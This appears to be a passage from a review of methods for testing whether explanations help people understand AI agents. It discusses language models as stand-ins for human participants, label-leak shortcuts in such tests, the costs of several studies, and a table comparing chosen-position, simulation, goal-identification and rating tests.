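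Replacing the names of the categories with labels such as "Class 1" prevents the stand-in from simply classifying the text itself, but explanations can then score well just by revealing which label belongs to which category. Poché and colleagues wrote explanations that revealed only this and gave no information about how the classifier worked, and these got the highest scores.

The same could happen with games. A language model that has read about noughts and crosses can predict a good agent's moves from its own knowledge. If researchers disguise the game, as Ai and colleagues did with the Island Game, an explanation could help a lot just by revealing that the game is noughts and crosses. People have background knowledge too, so tests on them can have the same problems.

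Poché and colleagues recommend testing more of the cases that the AI system gets wrong, using several language models, choosing tasks that language models cannot easily solve, and including an explanation that only gives away the labels. They tested language models with up to 15 billion parameters and without step-by-step reasoning, so the most capable models of 2026 might use explanations better. But those models also know more about most tasks, so they could ignore the explanations even more easily. A language model's score cannot replace evidence about people, whose memory and background knowledge are different.

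### Choosing a test

The quickest test for participants is not always the easiest for researchers to run. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' prediction task took an average of seven minutes and were paid $2 each, while those in the decision task took ten minutes and were paid $5. Participants in the goal-identification survey took about 14 minutes and were paid £5, but the researchers also had to train four agents for ten million steps each. Siu and colleagues paid their Hanabi players only $350 in total, but each session took 1.5 to 2.5 hours over a video call. Poché and colleagues did not need participants, but their project used 590 hours of computing on high-end graphics processors.

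Play is a good test of whether people can remember a strategy and use it under pressure, but a poor one if the agent has a harmful goal, its strategy would lose, or the important positions rarely arise. Researchers can also combine tests with little extra effort. For example, after the last game they can ask players to predict the agent's move in ten chosen positions.

| Test | What it measures | What it misses | What it costs | When play is the better choice |
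|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen positions | Whether people find the agent's move where ordinary good play would differ | Whether they would recognise the moment in a game and win more often | Little time per question, but careful selection of positions and sometimes scarce experts | The claim is that people can use the strategy throughout a game |
| Forward simulation | Whether people can predict the agent's next action | Long-term plans, and whether people relied on the explanation, common sense or a chart in front of them | A few minutes per person | People will have to decide for themselves whether to use the strategy |
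| Counterfactual simulation | Whether people know which changes to a situation would alter the agent's action | Whether they can choose good actions themselves | Work to create changed situations, and sometimes a lot of computation to check the answers | The aim is better results, and the opponent will create many new situations anyway |
| Goal identification | Whether people can tell what the agent is trying to achieve | Whether they know how it pursues the goal or could do the same | Training a separate agent for each goal | Everyone already knows the goal, as in chess |
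| Ratings of trust, preference and understanding | What people believe about the agent and whether they would want to use it | Whether those beliefs are correct | Almost nothing if people are already taking part in a study | The claim is about what people can do |
| Language models as stand-ins | Whether a language model can predict the agent after receiving an explanation | Whether people could do so, and whether the language model used the explanation | Computing time, but no participants | The claim is about people, and the stand-ins have already helped to remove the weakest explanations |
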